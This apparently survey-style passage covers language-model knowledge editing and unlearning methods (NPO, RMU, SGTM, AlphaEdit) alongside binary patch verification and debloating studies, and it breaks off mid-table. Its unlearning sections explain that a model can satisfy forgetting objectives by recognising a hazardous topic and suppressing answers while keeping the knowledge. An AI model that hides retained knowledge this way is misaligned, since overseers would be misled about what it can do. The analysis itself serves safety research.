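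Corrections arrive over time, so a network may need repeated edits. If each edit protects only the original keys, the worst-case size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Also protecting the keys of earlier edits slows this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues' method also subtracts the effect that earlier edits already have on the new key. For a single layer, this gives the same weights as calculating all the edits together, apart from rounding errors, and the worst-case size stops growing.

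Researchers made 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, to Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. At the end, 91.3% of the edits still worked. The model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But it kept its original output on only 8.8% of the unrelated prompts, and this figure had already fallen to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that edits have not changed unrelated outputs.

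*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that edits single neurons to stop models from reciting passages of their training text, such as the rest of a sentence that begins "It is a truth universally acknowledged". Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. The researchers calculate a new vector that makes one word less likely and changes the scores of all other words as little as possible. Switching the neuron off would instead remove everything it contributes, including to other subjects. The researchers say the edit suppresses a passage after a given opening, and they don't claim that it removes the underlying information.

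### Training a model to forget

Locate-then-edit methods need a list of facts with replacement answers, which nobody can write for a subject as broad as hazardous biology. Unlearning needs only two collections of text, a forget set that covers the subject to remove and a retain set that represents everything else. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the usual objective as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, where λ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize this sum. Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

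The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001. Because the loss has no upper limit, training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the model often collapses. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set to counteract this.

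Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits how far training lowers a text's probability by comparing the model with its original version. If r is the new probability of the text divided by the original probability, the NPO loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting. With β at 1, the loss is 1.39 before training starts, 0.19 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and 0.02 at a hundredth, where lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. The variant SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text.

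Other methods train the model to give a replacement response. "I don't know" (IDK) training, for example, teaches the model to answer questions from the forget set with refusals.

Gradient ascent and NPO reward a model for making certain texts unlikely, and IDK rewards it for refusing. A model can meet either objective without losing the knowledge if it learns to recognize the subject and block the answer at the last step, much as Samanta and colleagues' toy network did. None of these objectives measures what knowledge remains in the network. The retain loss may even favour a small block of this kind, because removing knowledge shared with other subjects would make the model worse on the retain set.

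### Scrambling internal representations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with the hazardous-knowledge questions described earlier. On text from the forget set, RMU trains the activations at a chosen layer to match a large random vector. On text from the retain set, it trains them to stay as they were. If M(x) stands for the edited model's activations on text x and M₀(x) for the original's, the two losses are

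forget: ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

retain: ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

where u is a random direction, chosen once and then kept fixed, and c sets the length of the target vector. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, which makes RMU cheap enough for models with 34 billion parameters.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" some hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" the same topic, and pushed the model's activations in the resulting direction. RMU uses a random direction, which gives the later layers an input they can't use but doesn't represent ignorance or anything else.

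On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so no part of the training objective rewarded keeping those subjects. The researchers had collected more closely related material on ordinary biology and computing, but found that using it tended to restore the hazardous knowledge.

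RMU's objective rewards disrupted activations at one layer. A model can satisfy it by detecting a hazardous topic in the early layers and adding a large vector whenever that topic appears. The weights in later layers stay unchanged, including any that hold hazardous facts. In a binary, this would be like overwriting the start of a function with a jump to nonsense and leaving the rest in the file.

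*The WMDP Benchmark* offers evidence that more than this happened. Simple classifiers trained on activations from any layer of the edited model did barely better than guessing on the hazardous questions. But scrambled activations would produce that result even if the later weights still held the facts. One later analysis reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

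Both NPO and RMU remain in use in 2026, mostly as parts of newer methods or as baselines. Several of the twelve methods Fan and colleagues compare extend NPO or RMU to resist later retraining, for example by seeking weights where small changes have little effect on forgetting. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features alike and proposes disturbing only selected ones. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applies a null-space projection to unlearning. On Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, its method, UUE, lowered hazardous-knowledge scores more than RMU did, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

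### Keeping knowledge out or in one place

Developers don't have to worry about what remains after unlearning if the model never learns the subject. Data filtering removes unwanted documents before training, usually with keyword lists or a small classifier, because labeling so much text carefully would cost too much. These filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it removes is hazardous. Using it removes more than 8% of the training data. Some hazardous material still gets through, partly because it often appears inside otherwise harmless documents.

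Shilov and colleagues' alternative, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), lets the model learn the subject but tries to confine it to parameters that the developer can remove. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set out to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for it. Training then depended on how they had labelled the text:

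| Text | What training does | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | runs the whole network but discards updates to the ordinary parameters | reserved only |
| Labelled as other subjects | sets the reserved parameters to zero while it runs the network | ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | proceeds normally | all |

The network learns to work without the reserved parameters by training on the text about other subjects. After training, the developer permanently sets those parameters to zero.

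The method still works when some labels are missing because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialize in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly updates those parameters too. To measure this, the researchers trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

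In models trained on Wikipedia, SGTM removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, but it needed about 6% more computation than ordinary training. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much retraining after SGTM as after RMU.

Setting parameters to zero deletes what they stored, so SGTM's success depends on how much of the unwanted knowledge is stored in other parameters. Even complete removal would not stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt. The developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the removal and give it to trusted users, such as medical researchers.

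The 2025 models were far too small to score meaningfully on hazardous-knowledge tests, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same general approach to unwanted behaviours. It uses models with eight billion parameters for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and models with 32 billion for fine-tuning.

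SGTM has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't be used on models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge after training, in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, adds new experts, trains the model to use them for hazardous subjects, and then removes them.

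With SGTM's masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on hazardous knowledge after the new experts were removed, because masking keeps new information out of the original experts but does not remove what they already contain. REX therefore also trains the original experts to forget and steers hazardous text towards the new ones. Even then, removing the new experts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the hazardous-biology score in the rest of the model, so REX needed a separate cleanup step.

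## What can be proved about an edit

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For a small binary patch, a tool can often prove, for every input to the changed function, how the old and new versions differ. The comparable guarantee for a weight edit covers only a list of sampled keys in one layer.

### Why no tool can recover every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to recovering a binary's structure. If a tool could always determine which bytes can run as instructions, it could also determine whether any program P stops, because someone could build a binary that runs P and then jumps to a block of bytes that nothing else uses. Those bytes run only if P stops. No tool can always determine whether two programs behave alike either, because two programs that run P and then print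 different messages behave alike only if P never stops.

Practical tools therefore leave some cases undecided, often because a program calculates a jump's target as it runs. *On Reducing the Trusted Computing Base in Binary Verification* (An, 2022) describes a precise method that may still miss part of a program's behaviour when it can't determine where such a jump leads.

Turing's result is about methods that must work for every program, but a particular patch may be easy to check. If two versions of a program differ in one function, a tool can compare them without analyzing the rest. The unchanged functions behave the same way in both versions as long as the changed function passes them the same data and leaves memory in the same state.

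### Comparing two versions of a function

*VeriBin* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that takes two numbers, `a` and `b`. It passes `b` to another function, `bar`, and stores the result in slot `a` of a table with 1,024 slots. The original version rejects any `a` of 1,024 or more but accepts negative values. The patch adds a check that rejects them.

| Value of a | Original function | Patched function |
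|---|---|---|
| 1,024 or more | returns −1 (error) | returns −1 (error) |
| 0 to 1,023 | stores the result of bar, returns 0 | stores the result of bar, returns 0 |
| below 0 | writes outside the table, returns 0 | returns −1 (error) |

The tool finds these cases by symbolic execution, which means running the function with a symbol in place of each input. At every conditional jump it follows both branches and records the condition for each. It then passes the conditions to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist.

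VeriBin uses the solver to check four properties. The patched function must not accept any input that the original rejected. For the inputs it accepts, it must write the same values to the same places in shared memory as the original, return the same value, and call the same functions with the same arguments. VeriBin does not analyze bar, and assumes only that bar does the same thing whenever it receives the same argument. The result covers all 4.3 billion possible values of a, and VeriBin reaches it without running the function.

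When a property fails, the solver can supply an input that shows why. *CBAT* (Fortuna, Paasch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified spacecraft controller. Message 42 changes the craft's course, and the original code then deliberately runs on into the next case, which writes to a log. After a maintainer removes the logging feature, the code for message 42 runs on into the following case instead, which deploys a research instrument.

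CBAT combines the two versions into one program, with separate names for their variables, and checks a statement about the combined program. Here the user asked whether the new version calls only functions that the old version called. The solver found a counterexample, a starting state in which register rdi, which holds the message number, contained 42.

With *cozy*, a DARPA-funded tool (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025), the user doesn't have to think of the right statement to check. The tool runs the original and edited binaries symbolically, pairs the end states that the same input can reach, and lists the differences in registers, memory and output.

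One example is a database program that joins a command, a user's role and some data into one string, separated by semicolons. Only the role "root" may delete data, but a guest can get around this by sending "DELETE;root" as the command. The first patch rejects any string with more than two semicolons. This stops the attack but also rejects harmless data containing a semicolon, and cozy produced an example of such data. A second patch, which checks only the command for semicolons, passed the comparison. In both cases cozy could show where the versions differed, but a person had to decide which differences were wanted.

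### DARPA's patch verifiers

In 2019 DARPA announced Assured Micropatching (AMP), a program to develop tools that could repair old binaries and prove that the repair had not altered the system's original functions. Engineers would then need days instead of months to test a patch. The program tested the tools mainly on heavy-vehicle systems, starting with development boards and moving on to truck engine controllers and a networked truck. Bratus, who managed the program, describes several of the resulting tools in *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware*.

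PATE, from the company Galois, compares the original and patched binaries and treats the original as the specification, so nobody has to write down what the program should do. Its proof is a tree in which each node represents a stretch of code without loops. Where the two versions sometimes behave differently, PATE gives the condition under which they differ as a logical formula over the function's inputs. For the table example, the formula would be equivalent to "a is less than 0". PATE doesn't need a model of the surrounding hardware, because it only compares the effects the two versions would have on that hardware. But because the original is the specification, any other flaw in it counts as correct behaviour.

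CodeHawk, the analysis engine behind a patching system from Aarno Labs, calculates facts that hold on every run of a program, such as the range of values a variable can take. The user edits C-like code recovered from the binary, and the system turns the edit into a small binary patch and reports what changed. Patches in the AMP exercises changed four instructions on average. In one exercise, the report listed 20 functions as unchanged and one as changed, and described how the changed function now responded to different inputs. The user then decides whether that response is correct.

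VIBES, from the engineering company Draper and Carnegie Mellon University, also builds the patch itself. The user writes the change in a subset of C, according to the tool's documentation, Draper's *VIBES*. VIBES then searches for machine instructions that carry out the change and fit into the existing binary. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes the result as a proof that the tool makes only the intended change. The proof treats the user's C code as the intended change, so if that code checks the wrong variable, the patch will too and the proof will still hold.

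DARPA's two-page summary, *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program*, reports that the program produced patches for known vulnerabilities with proofs that they preserve the original functions, and that this cut testing and deployment from months to days. It doesn't give the number of patches or any measured times. Wu and colleagues developed VeriBin under AMP and tested it on 86 pairs of original and patched binaries, ranging from 5 kilobytes to 120 megabytes. With some help from an analyst, it classified 80 of the 86 patches (93%) correctly. In all six errors, it failed to confirm that a safe patch was safe. Each pair took about 22 minutes on average.

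These proofs depend on several simplifications. VeriBin visits each block of code at most twice on any path, so it would miss a difference that appears only on the third pass through a loop. It also uses rules of thumb to identify the paths that handle errors, since the binary doesn't label them. For example, it treats a path as probably an error path if it is shorter than 80% of the average length. If it misclassifies a path, VeriBin may treat a valid input as one the program was supposed to reject, and never compare the outputs.

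The four properties don't require a patch to fix anything, so an unchanged binary would pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and define "safe" as preserving functionality, whether or not the vulnerability is gone. The properties also allow a patch to reject too many inputs. A patched table function that rejected every a above 500 would pass, because it would accept nothing new and treat the remaining inputs as before.

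### AlphaEdit's guarantee for sampled keys

A binary verifier can skip most of the program because a patch affects only the runs that reach it, but a weight edit can affect any input because all keys share the edited matrix. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by restricting which directions the edit can act on. Like ROME and MEMIT, it treats a matrix W as turning keys into values. It collects the keys to protect in a matrix K₀, estimated from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.

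If an edit adds Δ to W, the protected keys keep their values when

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, or ΔK₀ = 0

Each row of Δ must therefore be perpendicular to every key in K₀. To find the directions that meet this condition, Fang and colleagues calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. For an eigenvector u of length one, the eigenvalue is

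uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖²

This is the sum of the squared components of all the keys along u. If it is zero, no sampled key has any component in that direction, and an edit can use the direction freely. Let Û be the matrix whose columns are all the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and let P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps only its component in the free directions. The sampled keys have none, so PK₀ = 0, and for any Δ whatsoever

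(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The edit is now free to concentrate on the new facts. K₁ (the new keys) and R (the changes their values need) are as in MEMIT, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term makes the new facts work, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero and using PP = P gives

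ΔP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying on the right by the inverse of the bracket gives the update.

In the two-dimensional example used earlier for ROME, W doubles every key, and the editor wants (1, 0) to produce (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Suppose K₀ contains only the key (0.6, 0.8), so the only free direction is (0.8, −0.6). Without the term that keeps the update small, (1, 0) receives the whole change and (0.6, 0.8) receives none. But the unprotected key (0, 1) receives −0.75 times the change, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.64 times it received when ROME only treated (0.6, 0.8) as common. If K₀ also contained (0, 1), no direction would be free and the edit would be impossible.

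A real layer has the same problem, since 100,000 varied keys leave few directions completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is no more than 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate: by the algebra above, the squared changes to all the sampled values total at most 0.01 times the sum of the squared entries of the update. The bound is small for a small update but grows as edits accumulate.

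Keys outside the sample have no such protection unless they are combinations of sampled keys. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts. On questions about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing. MEMIT scored 65.7% and 51.6% on the same two measures, so the constraint helps. The loss on similar subjects is still large for a method with a proof of preservation, but it doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover those subjects' keys.

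The guarantee also applies to one layer at a time. A prompt gives the layer one key for each token. If one of those keys is unprotected, its value can change, and attention heads in later layers can carry the change to other tokens. Those layers then receive different keys for those tokens, and the new keys may not match the ones sampled from the original model. Later training can also change both the keys and W, because the constraint applies only while AlphaEdit calculates the edit.

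Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original editing scores at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, down from at least 97% at 2,000. They suggest that the layer may run out of free directions, which would fit the mathematics, since each new edit must also avoid disturbing the earlier ones. But GPT-J returned to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They couldn't tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

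On Gemma-2, a model family that the original study had not covered, only 45% of the edits worked. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step that rescales the MLP's output in a way that AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. The models they edited wrote incoherent text even when their editing scores matched the published ones. They could not establish whether the edits or a bug in the published code caused this.

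### Small edits with large effects

An edit can change very little and still be unsafe. In the earlier trampoline, a one-bit mistake let a length of −1 through. Small edits can also damage networks. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity, roughly the number of words the model treats as likely candidates at each step, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the edited model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

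When Yu and colleagues instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, average accuracy fell by less than one point, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. The weight, which they call a super weight, is in the second matrix of an early MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME and AlphaEdit edit. A change of δ in one weight changes the layer's output by δ times the activation that the weight multiplies. Removing a weight of 1 therefore changes the output by 0.5 if the activation is 0.5, but by 1,000 if the activation is 1,000. The super weight multiplies an unusually large activation, and the huge result passes through all the later layers. Restoring that result without restoring the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

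Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but their test doesn't show this. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, so a search by size may have missed super weights in the second group.

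Their training experiment is more informative because it holds the number of changed weights fixed. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on school science questions. Before fine-tuning, it answered 60.7% of them correctly. Training only its 4,096 largest weights lowered accuracy to 26.3%, about the same as guessing, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%. The number of weights an edit changes is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage it can do.

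A test can also understate such damage. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on the science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could no longer write, but it could still often pick the best of four answers.

### What testing alone supports

Where no proof applies, an editor has to rely on tests. Suppose an edited program or model fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

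n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so if n tests show no failure, the editor can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, this limit is about one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

VeriBin never approved an unsafe patch in 86 trials. By the same rule, even if all 86 patches had been unsafe, and typical of the unsafe patches it will check in use, its rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 3.5%. Many of the patches were safe, so the real upper limit is higher.

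The bound requires independent tests, and 3,000 rewordings of one question to a language model are closer to a single test. It also applies only to the tested version, not to one that someone has since compressed or fine-tuned. The tests must also resemble real use, so the bound does not cover attackers, who look for inputs that fail, however rare those are in ordinary use.

The spacecraft controller shows that the bound can be badly wrong even without an attacker. If a tester picked message numbers at random from all 32-bit values, 42 would come up about once in 4.3 billion tries. The modified program would almost certainly pass 3,000 such tests, and its failure rate on random messages would be tiny. But in flight, it would deploy the research instrument the first time the craft changed course.

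## Experiments on patched and trimmed programs

A patched program can misbehave because the rewriting tool damaged it or because the change itself was wrong. Researchers can check for tool damage by having the tool rewrite a program without applying any patch, since any difference in behaviour must come from the tool.

### Rewriting without any intended change

Schulte and colleagues tested ten rewriting tools in 2022. They took 34 real programs, including web servers, databases and an office suite, plus one that only prints "Hello World!" They compiled each program with different compilers and settings, which gave 3,344 binaries. Each tool took the binaries apart and wrote them out again unchanged. A rewritten program passed if it completed a trivial run, such as printing its help text.

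The researchers then had the tools make a real change by inserting code throughout each program to record which parts run. Fuzzers, which test software by generating many inputs, use these records to find inputs that reach new code. This time, a program passed if it worked properly with the fuzzer AFL++.

| Tool | Passed after an unchanged rewrite | Passed with inserted code |
|---|---|---|
| Zipr | 100% | 48.1% |
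| ddisasm | 85.9% | 70.2% |
| E9Patch | 78.3% | 36.2% |
| Reopt | 33.9% | 0% |
| Egalito | 29.4% | 0% |
| rev.ng | 23.5% | 0% |
| Multiverse | 10.8% | not supported |
| RetroWrite | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Uroboros | 2.9% | 0% |
| mctoll | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Zipr scored perfectly when it rewrote programs unchanged, but its score fell by half when it had to change them. A tool can also pass the unchanged test without rewriting much. Reopt seems to copy parts of the original file whenever its rewriting fails, and mctoll succeeded only on versions of "Hello World!" The scores for inserted code are hard to interpret because a zero doesn't always mean a broken program. Egalito's inserted code, for example, needs a modified version of the fuzzer.

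The researchers also ran full test suites on the unchanged rewrites of three of the programs, the web servers lighttpd and nginx and the database redis. They report that 395 rewritten programs passed the trivial run and 258 of these (65%) passed their full suite. The paper's counts for individual tools add up to 380 of 526 (72%), so the exact rate is uncertain, but by either count more than a quarter of the programs that passed the trivial run failed at least one test in the full suite.

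The tools did not cause all of these failures, since four of the 30 original redis builds also failed the suite. E9Patch's versions did exactly as well as the originals on all three programs. ddisasm's 60 versions of nginx passed everything, but its 30 versions of lighttpd all passed the trivial run and failed the full suite. Most of the other failures came from Reopt. How well a trivial run predicts the full suite's result therefore depends on both the tool and the program.

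Schulte and colleagues warn that the best scores are probably too high, because they shared their test programs and early results with the tools' developers, and the ddisasm and Zipr teams had the resources to fix specific failures. The researchers conclude that rewriting works well for the kinds of binary that a tool's developers have already dealt with, but not for binaries in general. A user can still estimate beforehand whether inserting code will succeed. A small statistical model that used simple features of a file, such as whether it still contains function names, predicted this correctly 80% to 93% of the time for Zipr, ddisasm, E9Patch and RetroWrite.

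Extra information in the binary helped some tools more than others. Among binaries that kept their function names and could load at any address, Zipr's success rate with inserted code rose from 48.1% to 64.5%, but ddisasm's fell slightly, from 70.2% to 67.3%. On binaries from a compiler that scrambles code to confuse human readers, ddisasm succeeded 85.2% of the time. So code that is hard for a person to read is not necessarily hard for a tool to rewrite, though the programs that this compiler could handle may have been easier.

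Newer tools, such as the reassembler SURI, have improved on some of these results. In the study that introduced SCRIBE, Dai and colleagues tested decompilation on about 81,000 compiled functions from standard command-line tools and from programs written for a DARPA hacking contest. They decompiled one function at a time, recompiled it without any intended change, put it back and ran the program's tests.

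When only the invalid C in the output of Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, was repaired, 66.2% of functions passed on average. Another 15.9% did not compile, and 17.9% compiled but made the program fail its tests. SCRIBE's corrections to memory layout and similar details fixed about four-fifths of the functions that had compiled but failed, raising the pass rate to 80.7%. The 3.4% that still compiled but failed are the most worrying, because a programmer may not notice that a function behaves slightly differently but will notice a compiler error immediately.

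The results also depended heavily on the decompiler and the compiler's optimization level. With Ghidra, a free decompiler, the pass rate was 46.5% even after SCRIBE's corrections. With Hex-Rays, SCRIBE succeeded on 89% of unoptimized functions from the command-line tools, but on 65% at the highest optimization level.

### Installing small security patches

To test real repairs, Dai and colleagues went through ten years of reported vulnerabilities in GNU Coreutils, a set of basic commands such as rm and sort, and five years of those in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. They kept the 14 that had a published exploit, which here means an input that reliably crashes the program. They copied each official source fix into the decompiled function and used SCRIBE to put the function back into the program. They counted a repair as successful if the exploit stopped working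 and the program passed all its tests.

SCRIBE succeeded on 13 of the 14. The functions ranged from 64 to more than 2,000 lines, and each fix took less than five minutes to apply. The one failure involved a function that used a pointer in a rare way that SCRIBE does not yet handle. With a sample this small, one failure is compatible with a long-run failure rate of almost 30%, by the same 95% standard that gives the 3/n rule. The sample also left out flaws that were hard to reproduce. Because the researchers copied the official fixes, the experiment tested whether SCRIBE could install a known repair. If an official fix left another route to the flaw open, the patched binary would too.

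The user study compared SCRIBE with recompiling the decompiler's output directly. Eighteen participants tried to repair each of three vulnerabilities twice, once with SCRIBE and once without, in random order and with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. They had the official fix, the decompiled function, and scripts to recompile, install and test their work. All 54 attempts with SCRIBE succeeded, in seven minutes on average, compared with two of the 54 attempts without it. Nobody completed the easiest repair without SCRIBE, although it only required changing the name of one variable.

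Three language models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) tried to repair the same three flaws. They succeeded in all 27 attempts with SCRIBE and in none of the 27 without it, even though they could run debuggers and submit up to 30 patches per attempt.

The researchers chose all three flaws from the 13 that SCRIBE had already handled, so the 100% figures don't measure how often it would work on a new vulnerability. The 3.7% isn't a general measure of how well people can patch binaries either. Participants could install any tools they liked, but the study did not require experience with decompilers, and a specialist might have written a trampoline instead. The comparison does isolate the difficulty of recompiling the function and putting it back. Everyone had the correct fix in both conditions, so errors in those steps caused most of the failures without SCRIBE.

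Jänich and colleagues tested Match & Mend on 30 firmware images (the software of devices such as routers) from four manufacturers. They picked six known vulnerabilities that affected many of the images and were in libraries that were easy to compile. This gave 131 cases, and the tool patched 126 (96%). In the other five, its analysis software failed to recover the structure of the library's code, so the tool produced no patch.

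A case counted as a success if the tool applied the patch and the library then passed its tests, which ran in emulation with the device's own files. The researchers acknowledge that this cannot confirm that the vulnerability is gone. The 96% success rate also depends mostly on a few repairs repeated across many devices. Three flaws in the compression library zlib account for 90 of the cases and one flaw in an audio library for 27, and the tool patched all of these. For the one flaw in a networking library, it patched three of seven copies.

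The researchers also ran a smaller test using exploits for 14 vulnerabilities in four libraries, each compiled at three optimization levels. A patch counted as a success only if the exploit no longer triggered the flaw and the library passed the same tests as before. Match & Mend succeeded in 32 of 42 cases, or 76%. Six of the ten failures involved two flaws where the tool lost track of data stored on the stack. In the other four, it matched the wrong pieces of code in the old and repaired libraries. The lower score may reflect harder flaws as well as the stricter standard.

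Even the stricter standard omits a check for new bugs. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that took several patches to fix, recommends checking that a fix stops the exploit, preserves normal behaviour and introduces no new bugs. The firmware test checked only normal behaviour. SCRIBE's test and the smaller Match & Mend test also checked the exploit, but none of the three searched for new bugs. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025), a benchmark for AI-written repairs to C and C++ source code, adds fuzzing and differential testing.

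### Removing features

A small patch affects one function, but debloating can affect the whole program. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of such tools, tested ten of them on 20 programs. Ten of the programs were simple commands such as gzip, six were of medium complexity, and four were complex, such as the web server nginx and the image editor ImageMagick.

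Eight of the ten tools removed features that a particular user did not want. Three of these could keep only a single way of running the program, while the other five took a list of features to keep. The remaining two removed library functions that the program could never call, so nobody had to choose features.

Over all 20 programs, 42.5% of attempts produced a trimmed program that could complete a demanding run of the features it was supposed to keep. For the medium and complex programs, the rate was only 22%. These percentages count every pairing of tool and program, including those where the tool failed because it could not process the program at all. Of the trimmed programs the tools did produce, 36.6% failed at features they should have kept. In five cases, a tool called CHISEL reported success without changing the source code.

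Brown and colleagues then looked for subtler faults with DIFFER, a differential testing tool they had built. The user gives DIFFER example inputs for the features to keep and the features to remove. DIFFER runs the original and trimmed programs on these inputs and on automatically generated variants, then compares the outputs. The outputs should match for a kept feature and differ for a removed one. DIFFER reports any crash, unexpected difference or unexpected match. The user can set it to ignore harmless differences, such as timestamps in a log.

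The researchers ran DIFFER for up to 12 hours on each of the 90 trimmed programs that had completed the demanding run. It found errors or crashes in 25. Another 39 still contained features that trimming was supposed to remove. The remaining 26 passed, or 13% of the original 200 attempts. Like any test, DIFFER can't prove that these 26 are sound.

The results depended mainly on what the tools were trying to remove:

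| Task | Tools | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing features from source code | 2 | 1 of 40 |
| Removing features during compilation | 3 | 5 of 60 |
| Removing features from binaries | 3 | 0 of 60 |
| Removing library code the program cannot call | 2 | 20 of 40 |

The paper reports that feature removal succeeded in six of 180 attempts, but eight tools and 20 programs make 160 attempts. The success rate is below 4% with either total.

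The tools that edit source did only slightly better than the ones that edit binaries, and almost all of their attempts failed too, so lack of source code was probably not the main obstacle. The most successful tool, which succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, edits binaries, and its task was to remove library code that the program could not call. Structural analysis can usually determine whether a program can reach a function, but not whether a user needs it, because that depends on what the user wants.

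The results for RAZOR, a binary debloater that monitors example runs, show how misleading an ordinary test can be. Of the 16 trimmed programs it produced, 15 completed the demanding run, more than for any other feature-removing tool, but none passed DIFFER.

The trimmed programs were not clearly safer either. Many attacks chain together short sequences of instructions already in the program, known as gadgets. Debloating removes some gadgets, but rewriting the remaining code can create others. In the four complex programs, a tool called TRIMMER increased the range of operations an attacker could build from gadgets. By most of the study's measures, the tools changed little. One clear benefit was that 109 of 136 trimmed programs had no gadgets left at their original addresses, so an attack that relied on those addresses would need rewriting.

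Tests like DIFFER can show that a trimmed program misbehaves, but not how much code a tool removed by mistake. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues measured this in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026) by trimming 11 programs by hand at the source level and comparing the results with the tools' output. For the command mkdir, for example, they kept only the option that creates a directory with chosen permissions, which reduced the source from 5,673 lines to 2,967. Two researchers trimmed each program independently, and their agreement averaged about 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

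| Tool | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | 73% | 10% |
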